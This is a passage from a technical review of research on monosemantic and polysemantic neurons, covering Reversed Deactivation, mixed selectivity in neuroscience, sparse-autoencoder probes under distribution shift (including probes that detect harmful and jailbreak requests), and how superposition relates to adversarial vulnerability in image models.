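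The tuned results are harder to dismiss, at least for rainfall. The absolute error fell by 0.5% and the squared error by 3.8%, from 309.96 to 298.16. But Wang and colleagues searched 25 combinations of settings and didn't tune the two simpler methods. Inhibiting up to 100 neurons at a time is also similar to applying more dropout. Their significance tests comparing the original models with the tuned ones gave p-values of 0.02 for GLUE, 0.07 for ImageNet and 0.06 for rainfall. Only the GLUE result is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and that comparison uses the borrowed baseline.

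Wang and colleagues expected larger benefits from inhibiting neurons during pretraining, when a model acquires its general abilities. They had the resources to test this only on the rainfall network. With Reversed Deactivation in pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning afterwards, the network's squared error was 1.3% lower than without Reversed Deactivation.

### Pretraining language models

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, applied the idea to pretraining Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Reversed Deactivation lowered average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks, from 46.7% to 39.3% for the smallest model and from 56.4% to 54.4% for the largest. The researchers attribute this to the method's assumption that a neuron's original output is right, which is often false early in training.

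They replaced it with a direct penalty. In the two middle layers, they select roughly the 2% of activations with the highest Monosemantic Scale and add

$$\log\left(z-\bar z\right)^2$$

to the loss for each, with a very small weight. This pulls unusual activations towards their means. They also trained models with 20% dropout for comparison, which makes this a better test than the 2024 experiments. The averages below are our calculation from the scores on the three benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and SciQ. "Five-shot" means that the model saw five solved examples first:

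| Model | Test | Ordinary | Dropout | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Zero-shot | 46.7 | 46.5 | 47.8 |
| 70M | Five-shot | 39.1 | 39.3 | 40.9 |
| 410M | Zero-shot | 52.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| 410M | Five-shot | 44.2 | 44.1 | 44.8 |
| 2.8B | Zero-shot | 56.4 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| 2.8B | Five-shot | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.1 |

The penalty improves on ordinary training in every comparison, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and on dropout in five of six. This is some evidence that it does more than a generic regulariser. But the researchers report one score per setting without margins of error, and SciQ has only 1,000 test questions, so sampling error alone is around 1.5 points. ARC-Challenge questions usually have four options, and every model in the table scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so small differences on that benchmark are weak evidence.

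The models did much better than guessing on ARC-Easy, a simpler set of questions from the same source, and there the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. The 2.8-billion-parameter model dropped from 52.2% to 50.4% without examples and from 55.2% to 53.6% with five. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons work like memorised facts, which help with easy questions and hinder harder ones. This would explain the opposite results on the two sets, but so would a small general loss of knowledge combined with chance differences on questions that the models can't answer. The researchers also stopped training after a tenth of Pythia's usual number of steps, so it isn't clear whether any gain would remain after a full run.

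### Do larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons?

Yan and colleagues challenged the hypothesis behind this work, that larger models are less monosemantic. They measured monosemanticity with the product of a neuron's weights and bias, and found no consistent relationship with model size. In the Pythia family, the 410-million-parameter model scores higher than the 6.9-billion one, as the hypothesis predicts, but the 1-billion model scores lower than the 1.4-billion one. The two largest versions of GPT-2 (774 million and 1.5 billion parameters) score higher than the medium one (355 million). GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, scores lower than all three.

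Wang and colleagues replied in 2025 with their own measure. They took 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and used texts in nine categories, such as nine languages. For each neuron, they found the category with the highest average Monosemantic Scale and tested how far its scores differed from those for all the texts. The difference was smaller in larger models for each of three sets of categories.

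The two groups used different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Yan and colleagues warn that models of different sizes may differ in their training data and methods, which is a particular problem when comparing GPT-Neo with GPT-2. The Pythia models are a fairer comparison.

However, the newer result doesn't show that neurons in larger models have more meanings. Suppose a small model has 1,000 neurons, 90 of which each detect one language. A larger model has 10,000 neurons, with the same 90 language detectors, and each of its other neurons detects one narrower concept, such as legal vocabulary or recipes. Every neuron in both models has a single meaning, but a random neuron in the larger model is a tenth as likely to detect a language. The test would therefore find a smaller difference, making the larger model look less monosemantic. Even if larger models do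 have more neurons with mixed meanings, they also have more capacity, so the correlation wouldn't show that mixing makes them better.

### The case for mixed coding

There are still good reasons to think that mixed units can help. One is the redundancy that Marshall and Kirchner describe, which Reversed Deactivation encourages by forcing later layers to work without their most informative neuron. Many neuroscientists also argue that neurons with mixed responses let the brain perform more complex tasks.

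According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of variables. Their argument depends on how the variables combine. Suppose an animal has to respond when a shape is either red ($a=1$) or round ($b=1$), but not both. If one neuron signals $a$ and another signals $b$, a downstream neuron that compares their weighted sum with a threshold can't solve this task, because each weighted input alone would have to exceed the threshold while both together stayed below it.

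A neuron that signals $a+b$ doesn't help, because it adds nothing that the downstream neuron couldn't compute for itself. A neuron that signals the product $ab$ does, since

$$a+b-2ab$$

is 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise. The nonlinear mixture has added a dimension to the representation. As *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, the number of possible linear classifications grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With two yes-or-no variables and a neuron for each, a linear readout can produce 14 of the 16 possible ways to sort the four combinations. With three variables it can produce only 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536. Enough nonlinear mixtures make all of them possible.

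Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded from monkeys during a memory task and found such neurons more often in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which an animal had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one, the same structure as the red-and-round example. A fairly small number of mixed neurons accurately represented which way to turn.

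Mixed selectivity differs from polysemanticity. Many of the neurons in the navigation task responded to one particular combination of cues. A unit that fires only for things that are both red and round arguably has a single meaning, "red and round". InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron instead responds to either concept alone. Because cats and cars rarely appear together, its response is close to a sum of the two, which adds no dimensions to the representation. The neuroscience evidence therefore supports units for combinations of concepts more than it supports the unrelated mixtures that superposition produces.

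Extra dimensions also make wrong labels easier to fit. With units for $a$, $b$ and $ab$, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of the four combinations of $a$ and $b$. This flexibility helps with a complex task but could make the classifier more vulnerable to bad labels. Mixed coding could therefore raise accuracy on clean data even if Zhang and colleagues are right about noise.

Neuroscientists have a similar debate. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* contrasts the high-dimensional account with an older one in which neurons adapt to the task and represent little else. The brain may use both kinds of code at different stages. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys compared two numbers, and some of their neurons were purely selective while others were mixed. The neurons first represented the numbers along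 with details such as their order, then the decision, in a few dimensions that also worked for new pairs of numbers. Leavitt and Morcos's networks show a loosely similar division, since they could manage with less class selectivity in their first layers than in their last.

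## Do monosemantic features help when the test data change?

Zhang and colleagues found that monosemantic features gave gains of at most 4.4 percentage points on images that differed from the training data, far less than under heavy label noise. Lowering class selectivity, which pushes a network away from monosemanticity, also helped with blurred and noisy images. In language models, probes built on SAE latents have mostly done worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar text.

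### Noise, sketches and repainted photographs

Zhang and colleagues reused the ordinary, SAE and NCL features from their label-noise experiment on ImageNet-100. This time they trained the probes on clean images with correct labels and changed only the test images. They added Gaussian or uniform random noise at increasing strengths. They also tested the probes on sketches, on "stylised" photographs repainted to look like artworks, and on common corruptions such as blur:

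| Test images | Ordinary | SAE | NCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.4 | 42.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.6 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Uniform noise, strength 0.6 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Stylised images | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Corruptions | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

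NCL did best on every kind of changed image, and its lead grew with the strength of the noise. The SAE's gains were under one point except with the strongest Gaussian noise. In the label-noise experiment, the margins of error reached 0.4 points, so if these results vary as much, some of the SAE's gains could be due to chance.

The gains are small even as a share of the points lost. The ordinary probe lost 38 points under strong Gaussian noise, and NCL recovered 12% of that loss. The ordinary probe lost 32 points when 90% of the training labels were wrong, and NCL recovered 42%. On sketches, stylised images and corruptions, NCL recovered only 4% to 5%.

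One likely reason is that noisy images degrade the probe's input, and much of the information may be lost before it reaches the units. Wrong labels damage the probe itself, so a representation that makes them harder to memorise can help a lot.

The SAE's small gain may come from filtering. It keeps only the 256 largest latents, which removes disturbances to the others unless they are strong enough to push a latent into the top 256. This would work whatever the latents meant. The rotation argument still applies, so if the probes were trained with plain gradient descent, monosemanticity can't directly explain NCL's gains here either.

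*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) supports the finding for SAEs on larger pretrained image models. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did better on unfamiliar images than those trained on the original representations, and the type of SAE made little difference. The researchers suspect that training the SAEs on ImageNet first made the classes easier to fit. If so, the extra training on ImageNet may have helped more than having latents with single meanings.

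### Lower class selectivity and corrupted images

After their work on clean images, Leavitt and Morcos took networks trained with their selectivity penalty and tested them on corrupted images (*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, 2020). They used two standard benchmarks: Tiny ImageNet-C, with 15 types of corruption, and CIFAR10-C, with 19, each at five levels of severity.

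Lowering selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C from 13.5% to 17% at the best setting ($\alpha=-2$). It helped with all 15 types of corruption in ResNet18 and 14 of 15 in the larger ResNet50. In ResNet20, it helped with 14 of 19 types on CIFAR10-C. Small increases in selectivity had no effect on ResNet18's accuracy, but larger ones reduced it. ResNet20's accuracy fell more.

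Part of the gain could reflect a better classifier, since ResNet18's accuracy on clean images also rose, but only by about two points. Even allowing for that full improvement, the share of clean accuracy retained on corrupted images would rise from 26% to 32%. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, reports that after correcting for clean accuracy, lower selectivity still helped with 12 of 15 corruption types for ResNet18 and 15 of 19 for ResNet20.

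The absolute scores may be low partly because Tiny ImageNet-C uses different photographs from Tiny ImageNet's own test set. Some of these photographs may be unlike the training images even without corruption.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading class information over many units dilutes the effect of a corruption. Whether it does depends on the kind of disturbance. Suppose a later layer reads a concept from the activations $h$ using weights $w$ of length 1, and the corruption adds independent noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to every unit. Then

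$$w^{\top}(h+\varepsilon)=w^{\top}h+w^{\top}\varepsilon,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}\varepsilon)=\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2=\sigma^2$$

The error has the same variance whether the concept occupies one unit or a hundred. Spreading the concept over many units helps if the corruption changes a few units by a large amount. If the corruption shifts one unit by $s$, the error is $s$ for a concept stored only in that unit, but $s/10$ for a concept spread evenly over a hundred.

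To see how corruption spreads, the researchers subtracted each layer's activations on corrupted images from those on clean ones, and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the difference. Low-selectivity networks needed more directions, particularly in early layers, which is consistent with dilution. But their outputs were on average more sensitive to small changes in the input, so greater overall stability can't explain why these networks handled corruption better.

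The researchers also tested whether robustness affects class selectivity. They trained networks with AugMix, a method that improves robustness by blending randomly altered copies of each image, and found that it lowered selectivity about as much as a mild penalty ($\alpha$ between −0.1 and −0.2). They conclude that selectivity and robustness affect each other. However, the altered images could have lowered selectivity directly, rather than by making the networks more robust.

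The benefit didn't extend to ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. Accuracy there was about the same at every level of selectivity.

### How can both findings hold?

Networks trained with NCL handle corrupted data slightly better than ordinary networks, and their units respond to fewer classes. Leavitt and Morcos's networks also handle corruption better, but their units distinguish less between classes. These results need not conflict, because the experiments changed different parts of the network.

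Zhang and colleagues constrained or rewrote only the final output, while the selectivity penalty covered every convolutional layer. In the earlier tests on clean images, much of ResNet18's gain came from the first three layers. If the same is true for corrupted images, the penalty may have helped by keeping early units from specialising in classes. This needn't make early units, such as edge detectors, more polysemantic. A network could have unselective units in its first layers and a separate unit for each class at its output.

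The studies also trained their networks differently. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs without labels and then froze them, while Leavitt and Morcos used labels from the start. In Leavitt and Morcos's setting, the penalty may act as a regulariser, which would help on corrupted images for the same reason it helps on clean ones.

Lowering selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images by about a quarter, while NCL raised accuracy on corruptions by 6%. The networks and datasets differ too much for a precise comparison, but the image results don't support consistently pushing units towards single classes. To settle the matter, researchers would need to apply both methods to one network, separately and together, and measure class selectivity and semantic consistency in each layer.

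### Latents with too narrow a meaning

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes with shifted text as well as with wrong labels. They trained probes as usual for eight tasks and tested each on 300 examples of a different kind. Three test sets changed the language of the text. Another three altered the spelling or format of names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two were deliberately extreme versions of tasks on grammar and logical entailment.

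As in the label-noise test, the researchers compared logistic regression on the activations with probes from a single SAE, this time one with about 131,000 latents. Logistic regression did better overall, and the SAE probes often generalised worse.

The SAE probes may have done badly because they relied on latents that predicted the answer only by accident in the training data. To test this, the researchers selected the eight most useful latents for each of three tasks on which the probes had done badly. One language model described what each latent responded to, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers then removed the least relevant latents.

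Using one latent instead of eight raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For the third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, the reported change is an "increase" of 0.077, but the paper's conclusion is that the task needs all eight latents, so the score presumably fell. Both improvements were much smaller than the original drop from familiar to shifted data, so accidental associations can't be the main problem.

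The task of detecting the phrase "living room" gave a clearer explanation. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. It apparently detects the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

That latent may be perfectly monosemantic. It fails because its single meaning is narrower than the concept in the task, and the two couldn't be told apart using the English training sentences. A monosemantic unit is robust to a shift only if its concept still predicts the right answer after the shift.

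Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found a similar problem with a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 and chose latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On new SQuAD questions, the best single latents were about 80% accurate, and ordinary linear probes were about 90% accurate.

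On other datasets, neither the latents nor the linear probe was reliably better. Both did well on equations, where a problem is unanswerable if it uses a variable with no given value. A few latents matched the linear probe on another set of passages. On questions about celebrities' ages, some latents did fairly well while the linear probe did badly. The latents did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

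Some latents often worked well on the other datasets, but they weren't the ones selected using SQuAD. Combining more latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Individual latents therefore sometimes represented a version of the concept that transferred, but the training data gave no reliable way to find them.

### Probes for harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected sparse probes to have an advantage under distribution shift, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses every activation. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by training probes to detect harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

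The training data contained harmful and harmless requests, some with a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes were not trained on.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and shifted data, with an AUC above 0.999. Single SAE latents couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they were almost perfect on requests similar to the training data but clearly worse on the shifted set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

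The limit on the number of latents is only part of the explanation. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. On familiar test data, these probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On shifted data, they scored 0.048 lower, a loss about 27 times as large. The SAE had apparently discarded information that mattered little for familiar requests but helped with new ones.

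The comparison favoured the linear probe in one way. The researchers inspected the latents and noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed such clues before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them and generalised less well. The researchers add that simpler methods might have found the same clues.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of the report that even a perfect SAE might not have helped. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which might be false even if every latent had only one meaning. He thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. Neel Nanda, one of the report's authors, replied that detecting harmful intent is the kind of task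 that SAEs should help with, and that a large gap suggests the SAEs haven't found the right concepts.

The reconstruction result partly supports Nanda, since a perfect SAE wouldn't lose useful information. But it doesn't address Marks's main point, that harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once. If so, a probe limited to a few concepts would miss the others, however cleanly the SAE separated them. Kantamneni and colleagues' pruning experiment resembles the test Marks prefers, with a language model in place of a person, and its benefits were modest.

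### New combinations of familiar concepts

A shift can also consist of familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a red circle for a network that has seen only red squares and blue circles. Researchers studied this problem under the name disentanglement before SAEs became popular. A disentangled representation gives each factor of variation, such as shape or colour, its own unit. Zhang and colleagues describe the performance of the usual methods, variational autoencoders and their variants, as quite unsatisfactory on real-world tasks. Researchers later looked for mathematical guarantees, for instance by requiring the network to build its output as a sum of separate parts.

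*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem under superposition. The three-colour code illustrates it. The code's first unit equals the amount of red minus half the amounts of green and blue. If each training image contains only one colour, a probe can detect red perfectly by checking whether this unit is above zero. But if a test image combines 0.4 of red with 1 of green, the unit's value is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the probe misses the red. If each colour had its own unit, a probe on the red unit would detect the red in this image.

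An SAE doesn't necessarily fix the problem, even if it has learned exactly the right three directions. The mixture lands on the point (−0.1, 0.87). A simple encoder that uses inner products and a ReLU gives 0 for red, 0.8 for green and 0 for blue, so the red disappears again. But only one mixture of at most two colours lands on that point, so a method that searched for it would recover the correct amounts.

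Sparse coding does this kind of search separately for every input. Given an activation vector $y$ and a dictionary $W$, whose columns are the concepts' directions, it looks for the code

$$h^{*}=\arg\min_h\ \tfrac12\lVert y-Wh\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The two terms play the same roles as in an SAE's loss. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder fitted to the training data. The encoder is much faster than the search but can fail on new combinations.

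The difference matters most when many concepts are active at once. For a million possible concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear search needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions per layer, which is enough only for the nonlinear search. Both estimates are rough because the theory gives them only up to constant factors.

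In controlled experiments, the researchers held out certain combinations of concepts during training and then tested on them. SAEs failed on the new combinations, while sparse coding with the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly. Sparse coding with the SAE's own dictionary didn't close the gap, because the directions the SAE had learned were substantially wrong. These wrong directions did more harm than the shortcut in the encoder. A classical method found better directions in small problems, but it also failed when there were many concepts.

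These results support the idea that separate units can help with new combinations, provided that the directions are right. They also suggest that poor results from current SAEs are only weak evidence against that idea. However, the near-perfect recovery required the researchers to supply the dictionary, which nobody can do for a real language model. With learned dictionaries, the search beat SAEs on all eight probing datasets for Gemma-2-2B. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it also beat probes on the original activations.

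### Robust networks with many concepts per direction

If robustness required monosemantic representations, the most robust image models should have them. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) studied this in CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They compared 39 models on ImageNet and on five datasets whose images differ from ImageNet's in natural ways, such as being sketches or showing objects in unusual positions. Many CLIP models keep much more of their accuracy on these datasets than classifiers trained on ImageNet, which typically lose over half of theirs.

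To count concepts, the researchers used about 63,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as streets, flowers, textures and colours. For each direction that the final classifier uses, they checked how well an image's position along it predicted each concept. They counted a concept as present if the average precision, which measures how well images with the concept are ranked above those without it, was at least 0.9.

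CLIP models represented between 3 and 16 concepts per direction on average, and most had more than 10. The robust CLIP models also represented more distinct concepts in total than classifiers trained only on ImageNet. Other CLIP models lacked robustness because they had learned from a smaller set of captioned ImageNet pictures, yet some of them also represented more concepts than the classifiers. Those trained on titles, with or without descriptions, represented many concepts, but adding tags reduced the number almost to that of an ordinary classifier. The researchers conclude that the number of concepts reflects what a model learns from text and doesn't indicate robustness.

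The counts probably exaggerate how polysemantic the directions are. A direction for bedrooms could pass the test for "bed", "headboard" and "pillow", although these are closely related. The directions also come from the classifier's weights, not from individual neurons. If we rotated the representation and the classifier together, the directions would rotate too and every count would stay the same. The counts therefore don't show whether individual neurons have one meaning or many.

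Crabbé and colleagues found another sign of robustness that does depend on the units. Many robust models had a few units with activations far above the average, and none of the non-robust models did. These units disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ImageNet, which also made the models less robust. However, a large activation does not show how many concepts a unit responds to. The researchers suggest that large and varied training data produce both the unusual units and the robustness.

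Earlier work had already traced CLIP's robustness to its training data, which limits what we can learn about monosemanticity from the comparison. Zhang and colleagues kept the training images the same and changed the representation, while the robust and non-robust CLIP models differ mainly in their training data. The CLIP results show that a network can be robust with many concepts in each direction its classifier uses, but not whether the same network, trained on the same data, would become more robust if its units were more monosemantic.

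## Does superposition make networks easier to attack?

Superposition makes toy models easier to attack. The more concepts a model stores per dimension, the easier it is to fool, because an attacker can make many small changes to unrelated concepts that add up in the one under attack. The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, and some of it suggests the opposite. That evidence also concerns overlap between the directions of concepts, which isn't the same as units having several meanings.

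### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. The attacker chooses a change $\delta$ to the input $x$, within a small size limit, so that the network misclassifies $x+\delta$. Random noise of the same size is usually much less likely to cause an error.

Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition gives attackers an opening. In a toy model that reconstructs a list of concepts, they compare how the reading for one concept depends on every concept in the input:

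$$\text{without superposition: }(1,\,0,\,0,\,0,\dots)\qquad\text{with superposition: }(1,\,\epsilon,\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon,\dots)$$

Each $\epsilon$ is a small overlap with another concept's direction. Suppose the reading is for "fur", and 100 other concepts overlap with it, half by 0.1 and half by −0.1. The network filters out interference by subtracting 0.2 from the reading and applying a ReLU. If an image has no fur but contains one of the other concepts at full strength, the reading is at most 0.1, so the ReLU outputs zero.

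Suppose each of the 100 concepts changes by 0.05. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the reading typically shifts by about 0.05. An attacker can instead raise the concepts that overlap positively and lower the ones that overlap negatively. The effects then add up to 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the network detects fur at a strength of 0.3 in an image that has none. If the direction for fur were perpendicular to all the others, the attacker could raise the reading only by adding fur, which would change the image's content.

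We can also estimate how the danger grows with the number of concepts. If the budget limits the length of the change, the largest possible shift in a reading is proportional to the length of its row of overlaps. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions. It implies that the average squared length of a row is

$$\frac1d\sum_i\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i^{\top}w_j)^2\Big)\;\ge\;\frac dm$$

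With 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, the worst squared error an attack can cause in a reading is therefore, on average, at least five times as large as it would be with perpendicular directions. This calculation ignores the ReLU, which can remove some of the interference.

### Varying superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea with attacks that added a vector a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of concepts per dimension, as the bound suggests. They hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, because there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve it.

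Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment using toy networks that compress 100 concepts into 20 units and then reconstruct them. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks and changed how often concepts appeared in the training data, from every input to a tenth of inputs. Networks trained on rarer concepts stored more of them per dimension and were more vulnerable. With the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between concepts per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

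Making the concepts rarer or more common also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in the data should hide the effect rather than create it. When fewer concepts are present, the ReLU switches off more outputs, and a small attack can't easily change those outputs.

With a more standard attack, which follows the gradient of the loss, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their concepts in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but the ReLU may be responsible. If "fur" and "wheels" point in opposite directions and an image has wheels at a strength of 0.8, the reading for fur is −0.8 before the ReLU, so an attacker has to raise it by more than 0.8 to have any effect. If the two directions had a small positive overlap instead, the reading would already be above zero, and any push would change the output. Vulnerability therefore depends on how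 the concepts are arranged as well as on how many there are.

### Predicting attacks and their transfer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied a classification task. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it answers. Because the rule for the correct answer is known, the researchers could check whether an attack had fooled the network or changed which class was correct.

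In this network, the change that most favours class $k$ over class $j$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $w_k$ is the direction that the network reads as evidence for class $k$. The attack therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k-w_j$. In an example from the paper, class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has direction (0, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 alone. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2 instead, the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.4 times as much as it lowers the evidence for class 1.

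The researchers found that actual attacks closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. But this match is weak evidence for superposition. The attacks follow the network's gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores, whether or not the directions overlap.

Varying the amount of compression gives better evidence. This table shows the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack:

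| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Each step to the right also adds classes, which could by itself make the task more fragile. But the network with five classes in five dimensions scored 92.0%, while the one with four classes in two dimensions scored 75.8%, so the number of classes can't explain the whole decline. In a separate test with as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks fooled it without changing the correct answer.

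The theory also predicts that an attack on one network will transfer to another if the two networks arrange their concepts in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by varying correlations in the training data. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks that started from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that appeared together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

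"The same arrangement" means the same up to rotation. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. This limits what we can conclude from the theory about monosemantic units. In the earlier fur-and-wheels example, the rotation made both units polysemantic without any superposition, and it wouldn't help an attacker. A network with more concepts than dimensions must have some overlap between concept directions, but polysemantic units alone don't make a network vulnerable in this way.

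### Attacks on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then turned to vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of small patches. They added a narrow layer just before the output to force the classes to share directions. When an attack made one network mistake a truck for a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The researchers checked how well the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects, leaving out the original and target classes. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they found:

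| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation with predicted side effects | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects well when the layer is narrow. This is partly unavoidable, because an attack can push a two-dimensional representation in only a few ways. But even a network without an added narrow layer can behave similarly. When the researchers increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

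However, the attacks succeeded almost as often with ten dimensions as with two, so giving the classes more room barely protected the network. Accuracy on corrupted images did rise with the width of the layer, and Stevinson and colleagues take this difference as a sign that lower capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability to attacks. Overlap between the classes affected what the attacks looked like but didn't determine whether they worked. Other concepts may still overlap in earlier layers, where this experiment didn't measure it.

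The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and in many networks that may be a weakness other than superposition.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, is the usual defence. If attacks exploit superposition, this training should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly and found that superposition fell, but they could eliminate it only with attacks 80% as large as the input. Gorton and Lewis trained their toy networks on equal parts clean and attacked data, with attacks a tenth as large as the input. These networks stored fewer concepts per dimension than ordinary ones and had about half as much interference on average. They also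 resisted attacks better than expected from their remaining superposition, so the training must have helped in other ways.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeated the toy experiment and found that adversarially trained networks drop more concepts altogether. In one version, with 30 strong concepts (maximum value 6) and 70 weak ones (maximum value 0.2), adversarial training dropped exactly the weak ones at every level of sparsity tested. Elimadi links this to Ilyas and colleagues' theory that networks rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that help on normal data but that small changes can destroy.

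The setup almost guarantees this result, though. By our calculation, the attack budget was about five to seven times the largest value a weak concept could take, so an attacker could easily overwhelm any of them. Elimadi also reports that each surviving concept's overlaps added up to nearly −1 on average, and interprets this as a preference for opposite pairs. But a total of −1 doesn't show that concepts form pairs, because each colour in the three-colour code has the same total (two overlaps of −1/2).

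Because nobody can directly count the concepts in a real network, Gorton and Lewis used SAEs as an indirect measure in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. At the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which would make sense if those networks stored fewer concepts. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another explanation. But Leavitt and Morcos cite studies in which adversarial training confined representations to fewer dimensions. That could make the representations easier to reconstruct even if the remaining concepts overlapped just as much.

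Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last part of the network from 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks work through many concepts at once, although unusual activations might also set off many latents in an SAE trained on normal images.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got mixed results with a different measure. They train an SAE and compute each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of concepts is then

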